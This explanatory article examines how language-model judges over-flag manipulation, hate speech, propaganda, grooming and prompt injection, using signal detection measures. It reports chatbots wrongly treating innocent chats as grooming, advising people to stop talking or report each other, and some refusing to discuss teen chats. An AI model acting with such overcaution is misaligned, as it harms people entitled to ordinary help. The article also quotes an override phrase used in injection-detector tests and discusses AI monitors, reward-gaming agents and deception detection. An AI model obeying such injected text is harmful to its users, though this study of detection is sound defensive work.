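# Over-attribution of manipulative intent by language-model judges of text

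## What a judge of manipulation decides and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to classify or score text by another author. Websites use such judges to screen posts and messages, researchers use them to sort transcripts, and AI developers use them to monitor the output of other AI systems. Judges often assess whether the author means harm, by manipulating the reader, deceiving them or preparing an attack. A judge that finds such intent more often than the evidence supports over-attributes it. Honest people then come under suspicion, and staff lose time checking the flags. A judge that finds it too rarely misses real manipulation. Test results differ on which error is more common, and much of the difference comes from what the testers counted as manipulation and how they counted mistakes.

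### A judge at work

The judge receives a text and an instruction written in ordinary prose. The instruction names what to look for, usually defines it, and may include a few worked examples. The judge then writes an answer, which can be just a yes or no, or a score.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest form of decision. It tested monitors, which are LLM judges that read the actions, reasoning or messages of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) and flag some of them for review or blocking. Each monitor saw a task and another model's solution, and had to say whether the solution contained misbehaviour. In a second version, it also had to quote the passage that supported an accusation. Judges in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had to give a decision to accept or reject, a confidence from 0 to 100, a reason,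 and the evidence behind it.

A judge applies a threshold to turn its reading of a text into a verdict. If the judge gives scores, its user can choose the threshold, for example by flagging everything above 70. If the judge gives only a yes or no, the threshold is inside the model. Nobody has set it on purpose, and an outsider can infer it only from many verdicts.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had people discuss public policy with a chatbot that was secretly arguing for one side. An LLM judge searched every chatbot reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had only the hidden goal.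 Both percentages are based on the judge's verdicts, so any bias in the judge would affect them, though the team did check the judge against human labels.

### What the judge has to find

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and distinguish it by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses that person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not manipulation, because it takes options away by force.

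Adversarial intent is the aim of attacking, exploiting or subverting a person or a system. It often appears alongside manipulation, but the two are different. A thief who hides password-stealing code in a file has adversarial intent without trying to persuade anybody.

Under this definition, an attempt at manipulation counts even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A judge that sees only the text cannot observe the outcome, so in practice it has to assess the process. But the process definition includes the word "deliberately", and a writer's purpose is hard to infer from the text alone.

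Take an invented message from a letting agent to a woman looking for a home:

> The owner will consider other offers after Friday. Send the deposit today if you want the flat. I'd hate to see you lose it now.

The same message, word for word, could be sent in five different cases. If the owner really has set that deadline, the agent is passing on a fact the woman needs, and this is ordinary persuasion. If the agent made the deadline up, it is deception. If the owner made it up and the agent believes it, the message is false but the agent is honest. If the deadline is real, but the agent knows that this client panics easily and added the last sentence to stop her from having the contract checked, the agent is manipulating her without saying anything false. If the sender has no flat to let and wants only the deposit, the intent is adversarial.

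One of the eight cues above is *false* urgency. A judge can see the urgency in the message, but whether it is false depends on the owner. Without more context, the judge can only go by how such messages usually turn out. If it flags all of them, it will wrongly accuse the honest agent as well as catching the swindler.

Appeals to guilt and fear raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) lists making someone feel guilty among the tactics people commonly call manipulative, but adds that it may not be manipulative if the person was about to do something seriously immoral. Graphic smoking warnings appeal to fear, and few people would call them manipulation. A judge told to look for appeals to fear will therefore flag some texts that don't meet the definition of manipulation, unless it also considers whether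 the fear is reasonable.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some see it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty belief or emotion, and others as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each account has cases it doesn't fit well. For example, nagging is a common example of manipulation, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything or tricking anyone.

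Philosophers also disagree about the manipulator's state of mind. On several accounts, the manipulator must intend to lead the target astray. Marcia Baron thinks this is too strict. In her view, a person can manipulate by aiming to get their way while being reckless about the means, even if they are unaware of that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who showers gifts on relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Manne argues that Joan is manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to. For Michael Klenk, a manipulator is careless about whether the influence shows the target any real reason to act.

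Whether manipulation requires intent is harder to settle when the influence comes from software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps those that hold users' attention. It may settle on methods that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that the algorithm manipulates, or say that it manipulates in a looser sense. One could also follow Klenk and ask whether the system or its designer took any care over how the influence worked.

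This dispute affects which flags count as errors. Suppose the letting agent writes "other offers after Friday" to every client out of habit, without checking whether there are any. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, a judge that flags the message has wrongly accused the agent. The same flag may well be correct on Baron's view or Klenk's. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only clearer and less clear cases. If he is right, some messages have no correct label, and departing from the official answer on one of them is not a meaningful error.

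### Counting the errors

Suppose, all the same, that a reference standard exists, meaning some accepted way of saying which texts are guilty and which are innocent. A judge then reads 1,000 messages, with these invented results:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all texts that are guilty, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The judge catches 80 of those 100, so its hit rate is 80% and its miss rate is 20%. The false-positive rate, also called the false-alarm rate, is the share of innocent texts that the judge flags. Here it is 90 of 900, or 10%. Yang and colleagues use the same two error rates for monitors.

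Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually manipulative. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flags are wrong, although the false-positive rate is only 10%. Readers often confuse these two figures, which have different denominators. Precision also falls as manipulative texts become rarer, even if the judge stays the same.

The percentage of correct verdicts can make a judge look more skilled than it is. This judge is right 89% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time. Psychologists who study human lie detection know this problem. People have a truth bias if they call more statements honest than really are, and a lie bias if they call too few honest. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on lie detection, points out that someone with a truth bias will score above 50% on a test that contains more truths than lies, which gives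 a false impression of skill.

When a judge's output includes a confidence level, calibration also matters. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the messages to which it assigns an 80% chance of being manipulative are manipulative. A judge can rank messages sensibly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it assigns 80% where 40% would be right. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-next-80b's average confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it, too close for anyone to identify the wrong verdicts from its confidence. Gemma-3-27b's confidence was more useful, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances.

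### Discrimination and criterion

A judge can raise false alarms because it cannot tell manipulative texts from others, or because it flags texts on slight evidence even though it can tell them apart. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the theory applies in any area of psychology where someone must tell two types of stimulus apart.

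Signal detection theory treats the judge as if it gave each text a single score for the strength of the evidence that it is manipulative. Manipulative texts score higher on average than other texts, but the two groups overlap. The judge flags every text that scores above a threshold, called its criterion. Raising the criterion reduces both hits and false alarms, and lowering it increases both, as *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains for doctors deciding which patients to send to a cancer specialist. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups, and it does not depend on the criterion.

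Two formulas recover these quantities from the hit rate and the false-positive rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ (read "d prime"), is discrimination, or how well the judge tells the two groups apart, and it is 0 for a judge that cannot do so. The second, c, locates the criterion relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is positive when the judge leans against flagging and negative when it leans toward flagging. For the judge in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22, which means that the judge discriminates fairly well and leans slightly against flagging.

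Now consider a judge that tosses a coin. It flags half of the guilty texts and half of the innocent ones, so its false-positive rate is 50%, which sounds like rampant suspicion. Yet d′ is 0 and c is 0: the coin has no leaning. Compare a judge that also flags half of the innocent texts but catches 98% of the guilty. Its d′ is 2.05 and its c is −1.03, so it sees the difference and flags far too readily. A study that gave only the false-positive rate would print 50% for both. The practical difference is large, because moving the second judge's criterion to the midpoint would cut its false positives to about 15%, at the price of missing about 15% of the guilty, while no change of threshold can teach the coin anything. (Some judges have both faults. One that flags nine texts in ten at random has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28.)

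Real models differ in the same way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied language models deciding whether a request called for a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often needlessly.

Chen and colleagues showed that an LLM judge's criterion can shift. Their five LLM judges reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and the judges could always see the evidence of the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its own work. When the customer reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described, the judges wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations if the assistant made no such claim and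 60% if it gave a detailed account of its checks. They caught nearly every error in both cases. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, but c fell from −0.94 to −1.59 and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, which suggests that the judges became more suspicious without becoming worse at telling correct recommendations from flawed ones. Because z is infinite at a hit rate of 100%, the researchers had to apply a standard correction, so d′ is less certain here than the rise in false alarms. The task also concerned mistakes rather than bad motives, so it doesn't show where the criterion lies for manipulation.

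The measured criterion, c, also depends on the test. Dong and colleagues warn that when c is calculated from yes-or-no labels, it reflects the mix of examples and does not carry over from one benchmark to another. Suppose innocent texts average 0 on the evidence scale and guilty texts average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge flags everything above 1.2. Its false-positive rate is about 12% and c is 0.2, which indicates some reluctance to flag. If the innocent texts are replaced with harmless ones that look suspicious and average 1, the false-positive rate rises to 42% and c falls to −0.3. The judge now appears inclined to flag, although its threshold is still 1.2.

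The formulas also assume that guilty and innocent texts are equally spread out along the scale, which may not be true. When a judge gives graded confidence, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) treats each confidence level as a separate criterion, which gives several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from one set of answers. The area under the curve through these pairs measures discrimination without assuming anything about the shape of the two distributions.

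### What counts as over-attribution

In the simplest sense, a judge over-attributes when it ascribes manipulative, deceptive or adversarial intent to more texts than the reference standard supports. The judge in the table does this, flagging 170 messages when only 100 are guilty. Its criterion is still on the cautious side, and it flags too many messages because there are so many innocent ones it can get wrong. A surplus of flags is therefore good evidence of over-attribution but a poor guide to whether a judge is inclined to suspicion, which can't be determined without the hit rate. Tests that contain only innocent texts can show how often a judge accuses wrongly, but they give no hit rate, so neither d′ nor c can be calculated from them.

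The owner of a judge may have good reason to want a low criterion if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculate the trade-off for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. The detailed account of checking removed about 7 misses and added about 105 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

All of this assumes a reference standard, and studies use three kinds. Some studies rely on known facts, either because the researchers built the texts or because records show what happened. Chen and colleagues knew which restaurants broke the customer's conditions. For one part of their collection, Yang and colleagues wanted examples of a model giving in to a misleading hint. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they kept only cases where the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the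 hinted wrong answer with it.

Facts like these establish what happened more easily than why. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling a statement as strategic deception requires claims about the speaker's beliefs and goals. An AI system may say something false because it is mistaken, because it is playing a part, or because its instructions have changed what it takes to be true. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be planning to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, one would have to watch how it behaves with an owner who is plainly sceptical. Similarly, proof that the property's owner never set a deadline shows that the letting agent's message was false, but not whether the agent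 knew.

Other studies use expert labels. Yang and colleagues had two specialists review each case in the hardest part of their collection, where a model games the rules of a task, and counted a case as misbehaviour only if both agreed. This gives cleaner labels but probably also removes many of the doubtful cases, where a judge is likely to over-attribute most. A false positive here means the judge found misbehaviour where the experts did not, and the experts may have had only the same text to work from.

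The third standard is lay opinion, in which ordinary readers say how a message strikes them. Their responses are good evidence of how recipients would take the message but weak evidence of the author's intent, and readers with a truth bias will miss some real deception. If an LLM judge flags twice as many messages as lay readers do, the judge may be over-attributing manipulation, or the readers may be missing half of it. Agreement among the readers is not enough to tell which is happening, because they may all be too trusting in the same way.

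## Tests on labelled dialogue, posts and news

Many tests of LLM judges use text that people wrote for other purposes, such as film scripts, social media posts and news articles. Human readers label each item, the judge classifies it, and the researchers count the disagreements. Error rates vary widely between collections. For example, GPT-5 Chat flagged 80% of the non-manipulative dialogues in a set of film scenes but only 5% of those in a set of courtroom exchanges. It also missed more than half of the manipulation in the courtroom set.

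### Film dialogue

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,000 excerpts of dialogue between two film characters. Three students read each excerpt and decided whether it contained mental manipulation, defined as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same answer on 2,915 excerpts, labelling 2,016 manipulative and 899 not manipulative. Most later tests use this unanimous subset.

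While trying out ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers noticed that the models tended to call dialogue manipulative when it was merely toxic, for example because a character swore. They then gave three models the 899 non-manipulative excerpts. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them as manipulative, or 35%. Two older open models from Meta, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B, flagged 879 and 895.

The evidence that toxicity caused these errors is weak. Wang and colleagues didn't count how many false flags involved swearing, and they had toned down much of the profanity before the students saw the excerpts. When they plotted a test sample by meaning, the excerpts GPT-4 Turbo judged correctly overlapped with those it got wrong, so no single kind of dialogue seems to account for its mistakes.

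GPT-4 Turbo also seemed unreliable at naming the techniques used in manipulative scenes. When it said that a character was playing the victim, the students' labels agreed only 6% of the time. For denial, the figure was 18%. It may have been treating ordinary complaints and denials as tactics. By contrast, it missed most cases of persuasion or seduction, finding only 40% of them, though 78% of its flags were right.

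Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, ran GPT-4 Turbo on 30% of the unanimous excerpts. It missed 187 of the roughly 605 manipulative excerpts (31%) and wrongly flagged 96 of the roughly 270 non-manipulative ones (35%), which matches the earlier result almost exactly. The paper reports that the false-negative rate was almost double the false-positive rate, which appears to contradict this picture of an oversensitive judge, but those figures are counts, not rates. The sample had more than twice as many manipulative excerpts as non-manipulative ones, so similar error rates produced about twice as many misses as false positives.

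The choice of model still matters, as the Llama results show, and so does the prompt. On a test sample of 583 excerpts, Wang and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo flagged about 40% of the innocent excerpts and missed 32% of the manipulative ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced its misses to 21% and raised its false positive rate to about 43%. The same change made Llama-2-13B flag fewer excerpts, and its false positive rate fell from about 99% to 74%. The labels have a smaller effect. When the researchers used all 4,000 excerpts, labelled by majority vote of the three students, GPT-4 Turbo missed 37% of the manipulative ones instead of 32%.

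Ma and colleagues' own method asks the model to summarise what each speaker intends before it gives a verdict. This lowered misses from 31% to about 21% but raised false positives from 35% to about 41%. Ma and colleagues consider the extra false positives worthwhile because early detection protects people's mental health. To check the summaries, two people read 50 dialogues and found that 82% of the summaries identified the right manipulator. But all 50 dialogues were manipulative, so the check couldn't measure how often the model invents a bad motive for an innocent speaker.

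### Later models and other conversations

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, tested newer models on the film excerpts and two other collections. LegalCon has 1,038 courtroom exchanges, and ReaMent has 5,000 conversations from unscripted web videos. Twelve students labelled ReaMent in groups of three, after each had passed a test that required 85% agreement with the film labels. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52, and the model tests used only conversations on which all three labellers agreed.

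None of the models in the table below was trained for the task. The false-positive rates were calculated from the precision and recall that Gao and colleagues report and the number of dialogues of each kind.

| Judge | Film: innocent flagged | Film: manipulative missed | Web video: innocent flagged | Web video: manipulative missed | Court: innocent flagged | Court: manipulative missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
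| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 1% | 84% | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 80% | 4% | 85% | 6% | 5% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 8% | 57% | 29% | 1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | 61% | 13% | 85% | 6% | 4% | 79% |

On film dialogue, GPT-5 Chat flagged about twice the share of innocent excerpts that GPT-4 Turbo did. It was right 73% of the time, but a judge that flagged every excerpt would have been right 69% of the time. It was no worse than GPT-4 Turbo at telling manipulative excerpts from innocent ones, with a d′ of about 0.9 against about 0.7. The main difference was in the criterion, c, which was about −0.1 for GPT-4 Turbo and about −1.3 for GPT-5 Chat. The two teams used different prompts, so this difference may not come from the model alone. The models in the table also date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

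In the courtroom exchanges, GPT-5 Chat leaned the other way, towards "not manipulative", with a c of about 0.9. It flagged four of the 81 innocent exchanges (5%) as manipulative. That is a small sample, but all four models showed the same reversal. Gao and colleagues don't explain it. Perhaps the models accept accusations and leading questions as a normal part of a trial.

Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, on labelled examples from the web-video conversations, and it did better than GPT-5 Chat. It flagged 23% of the innocent conversations and missed 17% of the manipulative ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7, compared with about 0.6 for GPT-5 Chat. The text therefore contains enough information to predict the students' verdicts fairly well. GPT-5 Chat may have misread the conversations or applied a broader idea of manipulation than the students did.

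Gao and colleagues also noticed that models can explain why a dialogue is manipulative more easily than why it isn't. A manipulative dialogue contains phrases to quote, whereas the case for an innocent one rests mostly on what is absent. In one web-video conversation, a speaker asks whether it would be a good time to visit, then abruptly changes the subject, and the other speaker ends with an insult. The students had seen no manipulation in this conversation, but a version of Phi-3.5-mini trained by an older method described it as guilt induction, an emotional appeal and a distraction tactic.

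Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, turned film excerpts into audio with synthetic voices. Their judge, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, flagged 16 of 90 innocent clips (18%) and missed 163 of 250 manipulative ones (65%). The researchers had chosen this model partly because it was less likely to flag innocent clips. In early trials they rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro and SALMONN because both often did so, for instance when a voice sounded agitated.

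*MultiManip* contains 220 multi-person conversations from the television show *Survivor*, whose contestants have good reason to scheme against each other. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) had five students label the conversations by majority vote, with a kappa of 0.429. About half were manipulative. In the main test, models had to name the techniques in use. The results don't give a rate of false accusation, because a judge that rightly detects manipulation but calls it denial instead of evasion still makes an error. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.31, so most of the techniques it named were wrong and it missed most of those present. When it had to list each person's behaviour before inferring their attitudes, precision rose to 0.31 and recall fell to 0.20. *SELF-PERCEPT* also reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.37 for this method.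 That can't be right if the paper averaged all three figures in the same way, because F1 can't exceed the mean of the other two.

### Hate speech and sensitive subjects

Judging hate speech also requires inferring a hostile attitude from words, and researchers in this area have looked more closely at which words cause false alarms. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, studied implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred indirectly. They took posts from three labelled collections, removed those with profanity, and kept equal numbers of hateful and innocent ones. Three models, now several generations old, each judged the posts in five question formats, such as a plain yes or no, a choice between A and B, or a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral".

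On the collection called Latent Hatred, the results were as follows, with ranges covering the five formats:

| Judge | Innocent posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20–32% | 24–37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33–63% | 7–39% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51–99% | 0–19% |

Zhang and colleagues diagnosed oversensitivity by comparing recall with precision, since recall is higher exactly when a judge flags more posts than are hateful. Mixtral's recall was 20 to 50 percentage points above its precision. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged slightly fewer posts than were hateful in four of the five formats, so it did not over-attribute in this sense, but it still flagged at least a fifth of the posts that were not hateful.

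One of the innocent texts was a news headline: "vandals target black women Maryland home". It names a group that often suffers racist abuse, and the words "vandals" and "target" describe an attack. A judge that looks for a vulnerable group close to hostile language will find both. To classify the headline correctly, the judge has to distinguish the vandals' hostility from the attitude of the writer, who is reporting a crime and expresses no hatred of the victims.

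Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics because the models made few such errors on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements whose innocent items are milder. One of these items is about Muslims migrating to the United States in the nineteenth century. It names a religious group, so naming a group may not cause false alarms unless the text also raises a charged topic.

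However, this comparison is weak because the collections differ in more than their innocent items. With the A-or-B format, Mixtral flagged 93% of the innocent posts in Latent Hatred and none in ToxiGen, but it also missed 84% of the hateful ones in ToxiGen, which milder innocent statements can't explain. A better test would change one phrase in the headline, for instance "black women" to "couple", and see whether the verdict changed.

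*A Qualitative Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Memes* (2026) describes a harmless meme that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified as hateful. Both models' explanations referred to derogatory language that wasn't there, and the study concludes that the word "Jewish" triggered the verdicts. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on the models' own explanations, which may not reveal the real cause.

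*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used sentence templates in which only the group's name changed, across seven protected groups. Four recent models achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.953 to 0.966 on these sentences, so the average of their false-positive and miss rates was between 3% and 5%. On a second labelled set, it was between 5% and 8%. These rates are well below those on Latent Hatred, but they don't show that judges have improved, because the sentences are different and GPT-3.5 Turbo had already done about as well on ToxiGen. The group still affected some verdicts on hateful sentences. One model, Hy4, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences about other groups.

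### Propaganda techniques in the news

In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find six propaganda techniques in news articles: name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. Media professionals had marked the phrases that used each technique. Nearly all the articles came from outlets with a reputation for propaganda.

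Doubt, which the labelling guide defines as "questioning the credibility of someone or something", was one of the worst categories. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 found 46% of the phrases that the professionals had marked as doubt, but only 4.5% of the phrases it flagged matched theirs. Claude 3 Opus found 25%, and 7.4% of the phrases it flagged matched. The definition helps to explain the low match rates, because it covers a reporter asking whether a minister's figures are correct as well as a smear. The professionals presumably relied on a sense of fairness that the prompt left out.

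Name-calling was easier to detect, and with the best prompt for it GPT-4 reached 35% precision and 29% recall. No false-positive rate is available for any technique, because nobody counted the phrases that didn't use it.

Part of the problem may be that the judge has to mark exact phrases, so it can recognise a technique correctly and still lose credit for choosing the wrong words in the sentence. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, trained smaller classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa on the same articles. When they changed the task from marking phrases to classifying whole sentences, the average F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.82.

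The new classifiers' mistakes show how surface wording can mislead an automatic reader, although these classifiers are not LLM judges that follow written instructions. The name-calling classifier could flag a report that fans had called a goalkeeper "useless", wrongly attributing the insult to the writer. The judges of the Maryland headline made the same error. The flag-waving classifier reacted to phrases such as "our state", even in a message of prayer after an earthquake. The fear classifier flagged ordinary reporting about when the next big earthquake might come, and the loaded-language classifier flagged a description of sugar prices as "languishing".

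The doubt classifier mostly flagged questions. Three experts who labelled a sample of machine-written articles agreed moderately well with each other about doubt, but the classifier agreed with them so poorly that Jose and colleagues dropped the technique from their analysis. They kept the other five techniques, on which the classifier and the experts agreed at least moderately.

### How the labels and the mix of texts affect the results

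All these error rates are measured against labels that are themselves opinions. Chen, Liang and colleagues gave new readers the text of 100 film excerpts from the unanimous subset, half labelled manipulative and half innocent. The readers rejected 19 of the 50 manipulative labels and 9 of the 50 innocent ones. Measured against the new readers' verdicts, the students who gave the original labels would have a false-positive rate of 32% (19 of 60) and a miss rate of 23% (9 of 40). GPT-4 Turbo's error rates on the same collection are only somewhat higher. A judge could therefore read these dialogues as well as a typical person and still appear to make many mistakes.

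Some of the supposed false positives may be correct. Jose and Greenstadt raise this possibility for propaganda, because the professionals often missed phrases on a first reading and accepted them later, when they compared notes. GPT-5 Chat's results on film excerpts are harder to explain this way, because it flagged 80% of the innocent excerpts, while the new readers saw manipulation in only 18% of those they checked.

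Manipulation is rare in conversation, so Wang and colleagues searched the film scripts for typical manipulative phrases and for scenes that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged, then filtered the flagged scenes with a second model. Gao and colleagues used a similar phrase search and flags from Llama-3-70B, then added some conversations at random. Many of the innocent texts are therefore ones that a phrase search or a model had already picked out as possibly manipulative. False-positive rates on them are probably higher than on everyday messages, and Llama-3-70B's 85% on the web videos is especially doubtful because its own flags helped to select the test texts.

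The high share of manipulative texts in the test data raises precision, the share of flags that are correct. About 69% of the film excerpts with unanimous labels are manipulative, and on the test sample 79% of GPT-4 Turbo's flags were correct. Suppose a judge with the same hit rate (68%) and a false-positive rate of 35% classified 10,000 messages, of which 100 were manipulative. It would flag 68 of those and 3,465 non-manipulative messages, so only 2% of its flags would be correct. If everyday messages are easier to classify and the false-positive rate falls to 5%, it would still flag 495 non-manipulative messages, and 12% of its flags would be correct.

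Wang and colleagues saw a smaller drop of this kind while building their collection. GPT-4 Turbo scanned the full set of film scripts, in which most scenes contain no manipulation. The researchers checked 1,378 of the scenes it flagged and found manipulation in 464, or 34%.

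## Tests with harmless text that resembles abuse or attack

Some researchers test judges on texts known to be harmless that share words, a topic or a form with harmful ones. Every flag on such a text is an error, so the share of texts flagged is the false-positive rate. The Maryland headline about vandals happened to resemble harmful text, and an AI agent's honest failure can similarly resemble cheating. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) justifies such tests by noting that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text can seem to work well and still block realistic harmless messages.

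A judge that never flags anything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmless text that looks harmful, so some tests add harmful counterparts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 requests, including safe ones that sound dangerous and unsafe ones for comparison. Some of the unsafe requests were made by removing or changing the detail that made a safe request safe, so a judge that treats both versions alike is missing that detail.

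### Ordinary conversations and online grooming

Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, tested six chatbots on eight real online conversations. None involved grooming (winning someone's trust, usually a child's, to exploit them sexually). Four were casual chats, two between adults and two between under-18s. The other four had sexual content, two between consenting adults and two between teenagers. They asked the chatbots whether a participant was at risk and, separately, what advice they would give. Asking each question ten times produced 3,840 answers.

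Prosser and Edwards graded each risk assessment from +2 (no grooming found, with good analysis) to −2 (definite grooming found, with harmful reasoning), with 0 for an inconclusive answer. They published average grades but no false-positive rate (the share of chats wrongly flagged). The averages below, calculated from their results, cover only the four casual chats.

| Model | Asked if the person is "at risk" | Asked if the person is "at risk of online grooming" |
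|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Every model did worse when the question named grooming. The effect was larger on the sexual chats between teenagers, where Llama 2's average fell from 1.1 to −1.7. Both ChatGPT models refused to discuss those chats at all.

The models often relied on weak evidence. Llama 2 and Mistral took a boy's interest in "stuff" to mean drugs, and Claude 3 Opus treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber as a sign that she wanted male approval. Claude also named different people as the offender when given the same conversation again, so it can't have been relying on anything one of them had clearly done.

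Some of the advice would have done harm if followed. Claude told two adults in a casual chat to stop talking, and sometimes to report each other to the authorities. It scolded a boy for pressuring a girl when he hadn't. Gemini told a child to put face-to-face friendships first. The ChatGPT models usually balanced safety against the benefits of talking online, but ChatGPT 4 also made the opposite mistake and suggested that two children who had met online meet in person.

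These models are several generations old, and eight conversations is a small sample. The grades also depend on the researchers' view that advice should respect people's autonomy. It's hard to dispute that the casual chats were innocent. In one of the sexual chats, though, the teenagers gave their ages as 17 and 14, and a careful reader might see some risk without suspecting grooming.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

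A prompt injection is text containing instructions meant to take over an AI system that reads it. For example, a web page might contain instructions for an AI assistant to forward its user's emails. Companies sell or give away detectors that screen text for such attacks. Most are small classifiers trained on examples rather than LLM judges, but they also have to recognise adversarial intent.

Compare these two sentences. The first is adapted from an example in Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, and the second is an invented twin:

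> Can I ignore this warning in my code?
>
> Ignore this warning in your instructions.

The word "ignore" can appear in a programmer's question about an error message or in an instruction telling an AI system to drop one of its rules. A detector that has learned to associate the word with attacks will flag both. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged Li and Liu's harmless example, and its internal weights were concentrated on "ignore".

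Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this error. They looked for words that were much more common in known attacks than in ordinary requests, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked the results. The error rates below are calculated from the accuracies Li and Liu report.

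| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 3% |
| Deepset | 95% | 66% | 9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 14% | 51% |
| GPT-4o (as an LLM judge) | 13% | 9% | 21% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 72% |

Trigger words seem to matter most for ProtectAI v2, which flagged NotInject sentences three times as often as ordinary text. PromptGuard and Deepset flagged most ordinary text too, so their false alarms were not limited to text with trigger words. GPT-4o flagged NotInject sentences only slightly more often than ordinary text. LlamaGuard 3 rarely flagged harmless text, but it also missed most attacks.

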